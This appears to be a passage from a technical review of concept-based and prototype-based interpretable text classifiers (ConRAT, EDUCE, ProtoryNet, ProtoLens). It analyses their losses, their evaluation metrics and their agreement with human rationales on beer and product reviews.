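In an example with two reviews and two slots, one review contains "smells of lemon" and "body feels thin", and the other contains "aroma of dark fruit" and "medium thick body". All four snippets count as present.

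| Slots | Probability of the correct slot | Total concept loss |
|---|---|---|
| Smell always in slot 1 | 0.9 for all four snippets | 0.42 |
| Swapped in the second review, same classifier | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 4.82 |
| Swapped in half of all reviews, classifier retrained | 0.5 for all four snippets | 2.77 |

ConRAT's penalties would not distinguish between these cases. EDUCE's loss also penalizes concepts that overlap, because the classifier can't tell two slots apart when both contain remarks about smell.

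EDUCE's word vectors are pretrained and fixed, so its generator has to choose different words to make two similar snippets look different, whereas ConRAT's selector can change the snippets' vectors. EDUCE's selector can still avoid the loss by marking a concept as absent, a shortcut that Antognini and Faltings ruled out by ignoring presence scores. But EDUCE predicts from the presence scores alone, so it couldn't tell documents apart if it marked every concept as absent.

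To measure the effect, Bouchacourt and Denoyer collected the snippets of all present concepts from the test documents after training. They trained a new classifier on some of these snippets and tested it on the rest. They compared EDUCE with a version that had no concept loss and a version that replaced it with an $L_1$ penalty on the number of present concepts. All versions had ten slots, and the figures are averages over five training runs.

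| Dataset | Version | Task accuracy | Slot identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | EDUCE | 97.0 | 82.4 |
| DBpedia | No concept loss | 97.4 | 25.9 |
| DBpedia | $L_1$ penalty instead | 96.5 | 44 |
| AG News | EDUCE | 87.5 | 78 |
| AG News | No concept loss | 88.2 | 31.0 |
| AG News | $L_1$ penalty instead | 86.3 | 56 |

The concept loss lowered task accuracy by less than one point on both datasets, while the $L_1$ penalty lowered it more and helped less. The AG News result is uncertain because its standard error of 6.5 points over five runs implies a standard deviation of about 15 points. The snippets were therefore much harder to tell apart in some runs than in others. On beer reviews the concept classifier reached 92.8%, and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank EDUCE scored about 60%.

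Without the concept loss, EDUCE scored only 26% and 31%, even though more of its parameters are specific to a slot than ConRAT's, in both the selector and the output layer. This suggests that ConRAT's slot-specific parameters would not be enough on their own either. However, the score can't identify the cause of the failure. If all ten slots consistently picked the same kind of content, each would be coherent, but the classifier could only guess which slot an excerpt came from.

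A high score is also ambiguous, because the test closely resembles what EDUCE was trained to do. Snippets that are easy to separate score well, whether or not they mean anything to people. If one slot always picked phrases containing a comma and another always picked phrases containing "the", the classifier could identify both perfectly. A milder example is an AG News concept that includes "his ever-growing swimming", "launch of a video display chip" and "illegality of downloading", which Bouchacourt and Denoyer call "less clearly defined". The classifier can also tell apart EDUCE's two palate concepts for beer, which a reader would probably merge.

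A different approach penalises variation within a concept directly. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, take the $n$ documents in each training batch where a concept is most active and compare the vectors $u_k$ that the model computes for that concept:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{u_k,\,u'_k}\big\|u_k-u'_k\big\|^2 .$$

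Removing the consistency term lowered a score for how well a concept's top words fit together on all seven datasets, for example from 0.46 to 0.40 on beer reviews and from 0.49 to 0.38 on film reviews. But on five of the seven, removing the separate term for distinctness lowered the score by as much or nearly as much. The consistency term had a clear benefit of its own only on AG News and CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews.

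### Prototypes as fixed reference points

In ConRAT and EDUCE, only the parameters that choose a slot's snippets define its meaning. Prototype models instead represent each concept as a learned vector, the prototype, and compare text from every document with it. *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory* (Hong, Baek and Wang, 2020) introduces such a model, ProtoryNet, which turns each sentence into a vector and assigns it to the nearest prototype. Two sentences with the same vector always get the same prototype, whatever reviews they come from, so the swap that ConRAT allows can't happen.

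Hong and colleagues add two terms to the prediction loss. With $d_{\min}$ for the distance between the two closest prototypes and $\sigma$ for the sigmoid function, the diversity loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}=\sigma\big(\eta\,(\delta-d_{\min})\big).$$

Because this loss depends only on the closest pair of prototypes, it doesn't reward duplicates, as ConRAT's mean cosine can. Hong and colleagues describe $\delta$ as a minimum separation, but with their settings of $\delta=\eta=1$, the loss falls gradually with distance and doesn't reach zero at $\delta$. It is 0.73 for identical prototypes, 0.5 at a distance of 1 and 0.12 at a distance of 3.

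The other term, the prototypicality loss, keeps prototypes near real text. It averages the distance from each of the $M$ training sentences to its nearest prototype:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{proto}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{\text{sentences }x}\min_k d\big(r(x),\,p_k\big),$$

where $r(x)$ is the sentence's vector and $p_k$ is prototype $k$. Without it, Hong and colleagues observed that prototypes drifted away from the sentences they were meant to represent. Every ten epochs, training also replaces each prototype with the vector of the closest training sentence. A reader can therefore interpret a prototype by reading a real sentence.

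However, a sentence's nearest prototype may still be a poor match. In a model for Amazon reviews with 200 prototypes, 92 matched no sentence in the validation data, while the most common one matched more than 40% of the sentences. Hong and colleagues removed rarely used prototypes, leaving between 7 and 23 per dataset. Only seven remained for hotel reviews, so every sentence is matched to one of those seven, even if none fits well. ProtoryNet's explanations also aren't additive, because a recurrent network processes the sequence of matched prototypes to make the prediction.

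Wei and Zhu (2024), in *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning*, combined prototypes with short snippets and a sum. They published this model, ProtoLens, at a conference as *ProtoLens* (2025). It slides a window of a few words along the text and computes the cosine similarity between each window and each prototype. A small network turns the similarities into one or more centres $\mu$ and widths $\sigma$, and each pair defines a soft mask over positions $t$:

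$$m(t)=\min\!\Big(\max\!\Big(\tfrac{R+\sigma-|\mu-t|}{R},\,0\Big),\,1\Big).$$

The mask is 1 within a distance $\sigma$ of its centre $\mu$ and falls to 0 over the next $R$ positions on each side. In the review "Pours hazy gold with white head smells of lemon body feels thin", with one word per position, $\mu=8$, $\sigma=1$ and $R=2$, the mask fully includes "smells of lemon" and gives "head" and "body" half weight. Unlike ConRAT's chunks, these snippets can vary in length. The model encodes the masked text, measures its similarity to the prototype and passes the similarities for all prototypes to a logistic regression. As in EDUCE, each prototype has a fixed weight, so praise and criticism need separate prototypes.

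The alignment step keeps the prototypes interpretable. Wei and Zhu group the training sentences into clusters and keep the 50 most central sentences of each as candidates. During training, they find the three candidates most similar to each prototype and average their vectors. The prototype then moves a fixed distance towards this average, or all the way if it is already close. The three sentences serve as the prototype's description. For example, the description of one prototype for film reviews consists of "There is great music on the soundtrack" and two similar sentences.

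Wei and Zhu report higher accuracy for ProtoLens than for ProtoryNet on all five datasets. But their ProtoryNet figures are identical to those that Hong and colleagues report for the version with a frozen sentence encoder. The version with a trained encoder did much better:

| Dataset | ProtoLens | ProtoryNet, frozen encoder | ProtoryNet, trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.903 | 0.871 | 0.914 |
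| Amazon | 0.937 | 0.890 | 0.918 |
| Yelp | 0.962 | 0.941 | 0.962 |
| Hotel | 0.963 | 0.949 | 0.961 |
| Steam | 0.931 | 0.876 | 0.924 |

Against the stronger version, ProtoLens has a clear lead only on Amazon reviews and is behind on IMDB.

Removing alignment lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points, and removing the diversity loss lowered it by 1.1 to 3.1 points. The diversity loss in the 2024 paper is the sum of $1-\cos(p_i,p_j)$ over all pairs of prototypes. Minimising this sum would pull the prototypes together, so the printed formula probably has the wrong sign.

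These tests measure accuracy, so the evidence for the prototypes' meaning comes from examples, which are mixed. For Steam game reviews, one prototype's sentences advise against buying the game and another's call it terrible, so the two mean nearly the same thing. In a negative film review, ProtoLens matched the words "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours" to a prototype about films that were hard to sit through. One of that prototype's three sentences is from someone who stopped halfway. The embeddings capture that both texts are about finishing a film, but not that one viewer finished and the other didn't.

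### Measuring coherence with word statistics

Researchers who study topic models have long needed to judge whether a list of words forms a recognisable theme. Their older automatic scores rely on how often the words occur together. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, applied two of them, UCI and UMass, to learned concepts. For words $a$ and $b$,

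$$\mu_{\text{UCI}}=\log\frac{P(a,b)+\epsilon}{P(a)\,P(b)},\qquad \mu_{\text{UMass}}=\log\frac{P(a,b)+\epsilon}{P(b)},$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that both words occur together and the small constant $\epsilon$ avoids taking the logarithm of zero. UCI is positive when the words occur together more often than chance would predict. UMass measures how often $a$ occurs when $b$ does.

Both scores can favour the wrong concept. In these invented figures, the probabilities are shares of beer reviews:

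| Word pair | $P(a)$ | $P(b)$ | $P(a,b)$ | UCI | UMass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aroma, smell | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.10 | −0.69 | −1.39 |
| aroma, taste | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.45 | +0.12 | −0.58 |

When concepts are scored by how often their words occur in the same document, a coherent concept that groups "aroma" with "smell" scores badly, because a reviewer who writes one word has less need for the other. A concept that mixes aroma and taste scores better, because most reviews that discuss aroma also discuss taste. This problem is especially relevant to ConRAT and EDUCE, whose concepts are meant to separate topics that occur in the same document.

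Li and colleagues tested these measures on concepts from inside a small language model. They rejected UCI and UMass because their scores varied too much between subsets of the data. The cosine similarity of word embeddings was stable and had a rank correlation of 0.70 with human ratings of the concepts' readability. A score based on GPT-4 reached 0.67 but was less consistent when repeated. Embeddings handle synonyms better, but they often place opposites such as "pleasant" and "unpleasant" close together. A high cosine similarity therefore doesn't show that an EDUCE concept contains only praise.

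Sun and colleagues compared four methods by computing $C_V$, a later score also based on co-occurrence, on the ten most strongly activated words of each concept. Within a dataset, the methods' $C_V$ ranking mostly agreed with how well people recognised their concepts. $C_V$ is less useful for comparing datasets. Cockatiel, which extracts concepts from a finished model, scored lower on film reviews (0.41) than on scientific citations (0.50), but people recognised its film concepts more reliably, answering correctly 83% of the time against 68% for its citation concepts.

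### Intruder tests and naming

Those human results come from an intruder test, which topic-model researchers introduced in 2009 with single words. Participants saw four texts and had to pick the one that did not share the others' concept, so guessing would give 25%. They picked correctly 75% of the time on beer reviews and 90% on AG News with Sun and colleagues' model, compared with 50% and 75% with ProtoTEx, an earlier prototype model. Representing concepts by prototypes therefore does not by itself make them easy for people to recognise.

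The results depend heavily on how researchers choose the examples. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested 56 features that sparse autoencoders had found in a small language model. They judged the texts themselves, trying to pick the one intruder among five. They were right 65% of the time on average and 78% of the time when the texts activated the feature most strongly. A test that uses only a concept's best examples will therefore overstate how coherent the concept is in ordinary documents.

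The choice of intruder matters just as much. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), sentences were clustered by the aspect of a topic they discussed, and GPT-4.1 had to find the one sentence in five that came from a different cluster. It found 94.6% of the intruders when the other four sentences were typical of their cluster and the intruder was random, but 72.4% when the four were picked at random from their cluster and the intruder came from the closest one. A random intruder mainly tests whether a concept is coherent, while one from a similar concept also tests whether the two concepts are distinct.

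In one of that study's errors, the model rejected a sentence that was about the same topic as the others but expressed the opposite sentiment. This would matter for ConRAT because a slot for aroma is supposed to contain both praise and complaints, so a judge could wrongly count it as incoherent. Showing the judge snippets of only one polarity at a time would avoid this.

Language models make such tests much cheaper. Paulo and Belrose found a rank correlation of 0.85 between their own scores and those of Claude Sonnet 3.5, although Claude tended to rate features as less interpretable than they did. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B found only 27% of the intruders, where guessing would find 20%, so a concept's poor score may be due to the model judging it rather than the concept itself. *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026) uses a language model both to find intruders and to rate from 1 to 3 how closely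 a topic's ten keywords are related.

Intruder tests don't require anyone to say what a concept means. Paulo and Belrose see this as an advantage because people may recognise a pattern that they can't easily describe. But users of ConRAT need names for the slots if they are to read its output as "aroma raised the score". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tests this more demanding requirement. Nine annotators saw only the words that are unusually common in a concept, as measured by

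$$\text{lift}(w,c)=\frac{P(w\,|\,c)}{P(w)},$$

and had to name the concept and rate how recognisable it was from 1 to 5. Applied to ConRAT, a word that makes up 2% of a slot's text but 0.2% of all reviews would have a lift of 10. Very rare words can reach a high lift by chance, so the study excludes words with too few occurrences. Word lists also lose the order of the words, so "not at all thin" and "thin" would both count as evidence for a concept about thin beer.

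People can also recognise every concept in a model but find that two of them mean the same thing. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) observes that researchers had no human test for this and usually relied on word overlap. It proposes Topic Word Mixing, which tests whether people notice when a set of words mixes two topics. People would probably see a single topic in a set combining "creamy mouthfeel" and "mouthfeel is wonderful", from EDUCE's two palate concepts, even though EDUCE's classifier can tell the two concepts apart.

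## Choosing the number of concepts, their length and a teacher model

Antognini and Faltings set ConRAT's number of slots $K$ and snippet length $\ell$ by hand before training, and compared a few values. They also tested whether the model benefits from imitating a teacher, a second network that reads the whole review.

### Five, ten or twenty slots

For the beer reviews, they trained models with 5, 10 or 20 slots. The annotations cover five aspects, so they kept only five slots of the larger models after training and matched these to the aspects by hand.

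| Length $\ell$ | Slots $K$ | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 90.95 | 48.96 | 37.59 | 41.37 |
| 20 | 10 | 91.35 | 50.02 | 41.96 | 44.86 |
| 20 | 20 | 90.24 | 37.78 | 31.19 | 32.84 |
| 10 | 5 | 89.64 | 47.60 | 19.23 | 26.90 |
| 10 | 10 | 91.25 | 48.12 | 20.11 | 27.97 |
| 10 | 20 | 91.05 | 35.71 | 14.84 | 20.71 |

Ten slots gave the best agreement with the annotations at both lengths. The gain over five slots is small at $\ell=10$ and could be chance, since each setting has only one reported figure. The drop at twenty slots is much larger, at 12 points for the longer snippets and 7 for the shorter ones.

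Accuracy reflects these differences poorly. It also peaks at ten slots, but only by 0.4 and 0.2 points over the runner-up, which is within the sampling error on 5,000 test reviews. At $\ell=10$, the model with twenty slots is 1.4 points more accurate than the model with five, although its F1 is 6 points lower. All six models learned partly by imitating the same teacher, which probably brought their accuracies closer together.

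The Amazon reviews show the same pattern without a teacher. The aim there was to find evidence for the label in one slot and against it in the other, keeping two slots and using 30-word snippets.

| Slots trained | Accuracy | F1, evidence for the label | F1, evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.3 | 24.6 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 75.3 | 33.9 | 21.6 |
| 6 | 75.4 | 36.6 | 23.6 |

No term in the loss rewards opposing evidence, so a model with only two slots is unlikely to use one for it. With more slots, one is more likely to capture complaints in a favourable review. F1 was still rising at six slots, while accuracy hardly changed.

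### Pruning by overlap

The procedure for discarding slots works on the finished model and needs no retraining. For each pair of slots $i$ and $j$, it measures what share of their words the two snippets have in common, and averages this over the validation reviews to get $\bar o_{ij}$. Antognini and Faltings don't spell out how they turn the pairs into one score per slot, but the natural reading is an average:

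$$\text{score}_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\bar o_{ij}.$$

The model then predicts with a presence score of 1 for the $k$ slots with the lowest scores and 0 for all others.

This score depends only on where the snippets are, so a low value doesn't show that a slot is meaningful. Suppose a model has six slots and the user wants to keep four. Two slots pick remarks about aroma and share 60% of their words, two pick remarks about taste and share 40%, and no other slots overlap.

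| Slot | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Aroma (two slots) | 0.12 each | No |
| Taste (two slots) | 0.08 each | Yes |
| Look | 0 | Yes |
| Bottle size | 0 | Yes |

Pruning removes every aroma slot but keeps two taste slots and the bottle-size slot. Removing one slot at a time and recalculating the scores would keep one slot each for aroma and taste, but would still keep the bottle-size slot. A bottle-size slot is realistic, because when Bouchacourt and Denoyer trained EDUCE to predict the palate rating, it learned a concept for numbers in some runs, with snippets such as "12 ounce bottle".

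Antognini and Faltings offer a similar explanation for the poor results with twenty slots. They expect concepts about the beer itself to overlap, so the five most separate slots may match the annotated aspects less well. The lengths of the longer snippets support this explanation. Twenty snippets of 20 words total 400 words, but the average review has 184. If the snippets are evenly spread, a new one starts about every nine words and shares eleven words with the one before it. The first and last snippets have a close neighbour on only one side, so they get the lowest overlap scores whatever they contain.

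But crowding can't be the whole explanation. Ten 20-word snippets and twenty 10-word snippets both total 200 words, yet compared with five snippets of the same length, F1 rises by 3.5 points with ten and falls by 6.2 with twenty.

The number of slots per aspect may matter more. With twenty slots, the model can divide each aspect among four of them, for instance by separating hoppy aromas from malty ones. Pruning then has to keep exactly one slot from each group of four. Choosing five slots at random would achieve this 7% of the time, compared with 13% for ten slots divided into pairs. The good results with ten slots suggest that pruning does better than chance there, or that the slots don't divide so evenly among the aspects.

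### What a longer snippet gains

Antognini and Faltings also tried snippets of 5 words. These are the results with ten slots pruned to five:

| Length $\ell$ | Words in ten snippets | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 90.4 | 46.6 | 10.9 | 17.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 91.3 | 48.1 | 20.1 | 28.0 |
| 20 | 200 | 91.4 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 44.9 |

Precision barely changes, while recall roughly doubles each time the length does. A snippet of $\ell$ words with precision $P$ contains $P\ell$ correct words. If the annotation has $L$ words, then

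$$F_1 = \frac{2P\ell}{\ell+L}.$$

The reported precision and recall imply that $L$ is about 24 words on average. With $P$ held at 0.48, the formula gives scores of 17, 28 and 44 for the three lengths, almost exactly those reported. Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from selecting more words rather than better ones.

No single snippet length suits every aspect. The annotated text averages 22.6 words for appearance, 18.4 for aroma and 13.4 for palate, according to *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021). A 10-word snippet covers less than half of the average annotation for appearance, while a 20-word snippet for palate includes, on average, at least six or seven words about something else. The words on appearance also form 1.6 separate passages on average, so one continuous snippet often can't cover them all.

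Readers may need more text than the models usually show them. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers guessed the sentiment of 100 film reviews from highlighted words alone. When the highlights made up 10% of the text, the workers were right 61% of the time, compared with 63% for randomly chosen words. Their accuracy began to level off only when they saw about 40% of the review. ConRAT's five snippets make up 27% of an average beer review at $\ell=10$ and 54% at $\ell=20$. The comparison is loose because Shen and colleagues did not divide the highlighted words into concepts.

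### Predicting the polarity of unlabelled aspects

ConRAT doesn't train on the aspect ratings, but they make it possible to check whether the aroma slot, for example, is positive when the reviewer liked the aroma. Presumably Antognini and Faltings read a slot's verdict from its own logits. Its accuracy was:

| Aspect | $\ell=5$ | $\ell=10$ | $\ell=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 91.75 | 92.25 | 67.71 |
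| Aroma | 91.85 | 91.05 | 74.85 |
| Palate | 94.37 | 83.80 | 77.16 |
| Taste | 92.35 | 91.85 | 80.58 |

Of the three settings, the longest snippets ($\ell=20$) have by far the best F1 but also by far the worst polarity, so they are the worst choice for someone who wants to read a contribution as "the look of this beer lowered the score".

The share of on-topic words didn't fall much for any aspect as snippets got longer, even though a longer snippet is more likely to run into the next aspect. Off-topic words therefore don't seem to explain the drop in polarity accuracy. For appearance, the share of on-topic words rose from 51.7% at $\ell=10$ to 57.8% at $\ell=20$, while polarity accuracy fell by 24.5 points.

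A likelier cause is that training constrains only the sum of the contributions. If $c_k$ is slot $k$'s effect on the log-odds and all slots are present, then

$$\sum_k (c_k+d_k)=\sum_k c_k \quad\text{whenever}\quad \sum_k d_k=0.$$

Suppose the appearance slot adds 1 to the log-odds for a good-looking beer and subtracts 1 for an ugly one. Subtracting 1.5 from this slot's contribution and adding 1.5 to that of the overall verdict slot leaves every prediction unchanged, but makes the appearance slot's contribution negative for every beer, even the good-looking ones.

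This freedom exists at any length, but longer snippets may make such shifts more common. At $\ell=20$, the slot for the overall verdict contains about 15 words from the annotated passage, compared with 9 at $\ell=10$. If those words are enough to predict the label, the loss does little to correct the signs of the other slots.

Crowding is another possibility, since only the longest snippets together contain more words than the average review. Antognini and Faltings also trained a model with five 20-word snippets, which would fit easily in an average review. Its polarity scores would help separate the effect of length from that of crowding, but they don't report them.

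The accuracy figures are also hard to judge without knowing how many ratings were positive. In the annotated reviews, *FR* (2022) counts 923 positive and 13 negative ratings for appearance, 848 and 29 for aroma, and 785 and 20 for palate, using the same cut-offs as ConRAT. Always answering "positive" on these reviews would be right 97% to 99% of the time, so even 92% accuracy would be worse than that. But Antognini and Faltings don't specify whether they measured polarity on these reviews or on the test set, which is balanced by overall rating.

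### Imitating a teacher

Knowledge distillation trains one model to reproduce the outputs of another, called the teacher. ConRAT's teacher is a recurrent network much like ConRAT's predictor, trained on the same labels but with access to the full text. ConRAT's loss includes half the squared difference between its output and the teacher's.

The teacher's probabilities carry more information than the labels, which are only positive or negative. Suppose a review reads like praise but has a negative label. The teacher gives a positive rating a probability of $q=0.9$, and ConRAT currently gives it $p=0.5$. The label alone produces a gradient of $+0.5$ on ConRAT's log-odds, which pushes them down. If the squared difference applies to the positive class, it adds

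$$(p-q)\,p(1-p) = -0.4\times 0.25 = -0.1,$$

so the misleading label has a fifth less influence. For a typical review, the teacher's term mostly tells ConRAT how clear the case is.

With five slots of ten words, the teacher raised accuracy from 86.52% to 89.64%, which means the model classified about 156 more of the 5,000 test reviews correctly. F1 barely changed, at 26.99 without the teacher and 26.90 with it, while precision rose by 2.3 points and recall fell by 0.4. The teacher therefore seems to have improved how the model scores its snippets more than where it finds them. With ten slots pruned to five, accuracy came close to the teacher's 91.4%.

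ConRAT may learn shortcuts from its teacher, and these scores would not show it. The teacher can use any pattern in the review, and ConRAT's loss rewards matching the teacher's predictions. For example, if the teacher has learned that people who drink from a particular glass give higher ratings, selecting a snippet that mentions the glass helps ConRAT match the teacher's prediction.

### Choosing without annotations

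Every F1 score above depends on human annotations, and Antognini and Faltings knew in advance that beer reviews have five aspects. Someone explaining decisions about complaint letters might have neither annotations nor a list of aspects, and accuracy would help little in choosing $K$.

Bouchacourt and Denoyer treat $K$ as an upper limit and let the presence scores determine how many concepts a document uses. With ten slots, EDUCE marked an average of 2.4 concepts as present in a news article and 3.5 in an encyclopedia entry. Their criterion for when to stop training requires no annotation and adds the task accuracy to the weighted accuracy of the concept classifier, which predicts a snippet's slot.

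The classifier's accuracy would be misleading on its own. On news articles, it was 89% in a version of EDUCE with a strong penalty on the number of concepts, compared with 78% in EDUCE itself. But that version marked an average of only half a concept per article as present, and its task accuracy was 53%. The classifier's accuracy is also hard to compare across values of $K$, because guessing is right 20% of the time with five slots and 5% with twenty.

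Language models can judge the concepts more directly. Sun and colleagues trained their model with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 concepts and had a language model decide which had a clear meaning and which were redundant. Task performance hardly changed, but the shares of meaningful and of distinct concepts both fell when the model had more than 20. These shares somewhat favour models with fewer concepts. If a dataset supports only 12 meaningful concepts, a model that finds all 12 has a share of 60% with 20 slots but 40% with 30. Counting the meaningful concepts as well would show whether extra slots add more of them.

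Hoyle and Boyd-Graber (2025) propose a more demanding test for topic models in *ProxAnn*. An annotator reads some texts from a topic, infers a category and then applies it to other documents. The best language models were statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator at this task. One could use the test to compare several values of $K$ in ConRAT, though ten-word snippets give a judge less information than whole documents.

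Sun and colleagues knew of no suitable way to adapt the number of concepts during training. A more recent method, *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026), adds concepts one at a time until the model is close enough to a teacher or stops improving.

The length $\ell$ has received less attention. Bouchacourt and Denoyer also chose the limits on EDUCE's snippets by hand. A language model could help here too, by labeling the aspect and polarity of snippets of different lengths. The shortest length at which its labels stop improving would be a reasonable choice for readers. Checking whether the slots' own contributions have the right sign at that length would still require ratings for the individual aspects.

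## Agreement with human rationales

Antognini and Faltings scored the text selected by ConRAT and by earlier rationale models against the annotations of the beer and Amazon reviews. The earlier models included RNP, the original method of Lei and colleagues. RNP-3P adds a third network that predicts the label from the unselected words, and trains the generator to leave no useful words unselected. Intro-3P also gives the generator the label that a teacher model predicted from the full text. InvRAT, by Chang and colleagues, discourages selections whose relation to the label varies between groups of reviews. CAR, which Antognini and Faltings ran only on the Amazon reviews, selects one snippet as evidence for a label and another as evidence against it.

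### Beer reviews

ConRAT's only label was the overall rating. Antognini and Faltings trained it with ten slots, pruned these to five and matched the five to the annotated aspects by hand. The rivals had more help, because the researchers trained and tuned a separate copy for each aspect on that aspect's own rating. The average F1 over the five aspects was:

| Model | $\ell=5$ | $\ell=10$ | $\ell=20$ |
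|---|---|---|---|
| ConRAT | 17.5 | 28.0 | 44.9 |
| InvRAT | 18.1 | 25.5 | 34.8 |
| RNP | 16.4 | 23.2 | 24.9 |
| RNP-3P | 11.2 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| Intro-3P | 11.3 | 14.3 | 21.3 |

ConRAT has a clear lead with 20-word snippets and a small one with ten words, while InvRAT is slightly ahead with five. The averages hide several aspects on which a rival did better. Each cell below gives ConRAT's F1, then that of the best rival:

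| Aspect | $\ell=5$ | $\ell=10$ | $\ell=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 19.6, RNP 21.1 | 34.8, InvRAT 36.3 | 55.3, InvRAT 49.6 |
| Aroma | 11.3, RNP 19.7 | 22.7, RNP 24.0 | 33.6, InvRAT 26.9 |
| Palate | 13.7, InvRAT 17.2 | 17.3, RNP 20.6 | 32.3, InvRAT 24.1 |
| Taste | 10.8, InvRAT 9.6 | 20.3, InvRAT 17.9 | 42.4, InvRAT 34.5 |
| Overall | 32.2, RNP 25.7 | 44.9, InvRAT 40.7 | 60.7, InvRAT 39.2 |

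With rationales of five or ten words, a rival method scores higher than ConRAT on appearance, aroma and palate. ConRAT scores highest on taste and on the overall impression, but it had a label for the overall impression. Excluding that aspect better tests whether ConRAT finds aspects without labels for them. ConRAT then averages 13.9, 23.8 and 40.9 at the three lengths, against 16.5, 21.8 and 33.8 for InvRAT.

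F1 also depends on how much text the annotators marked. If the annotation has $L$ words and the snippet only $\ell$, even a snippet with perfect precision can't exceed $F_1^{\max}=2\ell/(\ell+L)$. Dividing the actual score by this ceiling gives

$$\frac{F_1}{F_1^{\max}}=\frac{2P\ell/(\ell+L)}{2\ell/(\ell+L)}=P .$$

When all models select the same number of words, precision is a more direct comparison than F1. The reported scores imply human annotations of about 35 words for taste and 19 for aroma, so a ten-word snippet can reach an F1 of at most about 45 for taste and 70 for aroma. ConRAT's F1 is slightly higher for aroma than for taste, but its precision is 45% for taste and 33% for aroma.

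ConRAT and InvRAT have almost the same average precision at five words (46.6% and 46.4%) and at ten (48.1% and 47.1%). At 20 words, ConRAT reaches 50.0% and InvRAT falls to 41.8%. InvRAT's decline comes entirely from the overall impression aspect, where its precision drops from 89.1% to 59.0%. On the other four aspects, InvRAT improves slightly with the longer snippets and ConRAT improves by more than five points.

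The accuracy figures overstate ConRAT's advantage. With ten-word snippets, it predicted the overall rating correctly for 91.3% of reviews, compared with 84.4% for the best rival, RNP. But ConRAT predicts from five snippets, or 50 words, while RNP uses only one snippet of ten words. ConRAT also learned from a teacher. Without the teacher, a model with five slots scored 86.5%, two points above RNP. More text should make the task easier, yet RNP's accuracy was 80.8%, 84.4% and 81.1% at the three snippet lengths, so single training runs may well differ by several points.

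The researchers also measured how accurately each model predicted the polarity of the aspect ratings. With five-word snippets, ConRAT was more accurate than every other model on aroma, palate and taste, even though the others had been trained on those ratings. With 20-word snippets, it was 6 to 28 points less accurate than the best of the other models on all four aspects.

### Correlated ratings, headings and matching by hand

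Antognini and Faltings suspect that the rival models did poorly because the aspect ratings are strongly correlated, so a model trained on the palate rating can select a sentence about taste and lose little accuracy. In one review that Antognini reproduces, RNP selected the same words for aroma and palate. ConRAT's overlap penalty discourages this, but the rivals are trained separately for each aspect, so the copy for aroma has no access to what the copy for palate selected. Part of ConRAT's lead may therefore come from making all five choices together. A version of RNP that had to choose five separate snippets would help to test this.

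Later results support the suspicion about correlations. *MARE* reports that RNP's F1, averaged over appearance, aroma and palate, is 65.6 on the less correlated subsets of reviews from Lei and colleagues. On reviews with the correlations left in, RNP's average is 28.4 when it selects 10% of the text and 37.8 when it selects 20%.

The same collection of results makes ConRAT's lead look less certain. InvRAT averages 38.6 on these three aspects when it selects a tenth of the text from correlated reviews. A 20-word snippet is also about a tenth of an average beer review, but in ConRAT's comparison InvRAT averages 33.5 at that length, while ConRAT averages 40.4. The two InvRAT figures come from different samples of reviews, so neither is wrong, but the difference between them is about three quarters of ConRAT's lead over InvRAT.

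Many beer reviewers divide their text with headings, such as "smell:" or just "s:". Four of the five reviews that Antognini and Faltings print have headings. A generator could learn to start a snippet at "s:" and score well on aroma without recognising any words for smells. This would be a consistent concept in those reviews, but it would fail in a review written as continuous prose. The headings might also help the rival methods. Scoring reviews with and without headings separately would show how much the headings help.

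Matching slots to aspects by hand supplies information that ConRAT lacks, since nothing in the model identifies a slot as the aroma slot. Users would have to name the slots in much the same way, so this step is reasonable. However, five slots can be paired with five aspects in 120 ways, and picking the closest match favours ConRAT somewhat. The published scores also cover only the aspect that the researchers assigned to each slot. With ten-word snippets, the palate slot has a precision of 23.0%, so more than three quarters of its words fall outside the text that humans marked for palate. If most of these words came from sentences about taste, a reader would probably call it the taste slot.

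### EDUCE's precision for each slot

Bouchacourt and Denoyer published a fuller table for EDUCE, with the precision of all ten slots on four aspects. Five of the slots illustrate the range:

| Slot | Example of a snippet | Appearance | Smell | Palate | Taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | good head and lacing | 97.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | rich malt scents | 1.5 | 92.4 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| 2 | creamy mouthfeel that | 1.2 | 0.9 | 78.2 | 15.0 |
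| 0 | coffee and chocolate flavors | 0.9 | 55.8 | 1.8 | 40.6 |
| 4 | 12 ounce bottle acquired in a trade | 45.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Slot 7 clearly corresponds to appearance and slot 3 to smell, while slot 0 is divided between smell and taste. Slot 4's example snippets are mostly about bottles, dates and opening remarks, but 45% of its words are in sentences labelled as appearance, probably because reviewers mention the bottle in the same sentence as the pour. So the 51.7% precision of ConRAT's appearance slot with ten-word snippets doesn't establish that the slot is about the look of the beer.

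These figures are much higher than ConRAT's, but the task was easier. EDUCE trained on all five ratings at once, so separating the aspects directly reduced its prediction error. It had 260,000 reviews instead of 60,000, and the table shows only the best of several training runs. Its snippets are also 3 to 10 words long, so they more easily stay within one sentence.

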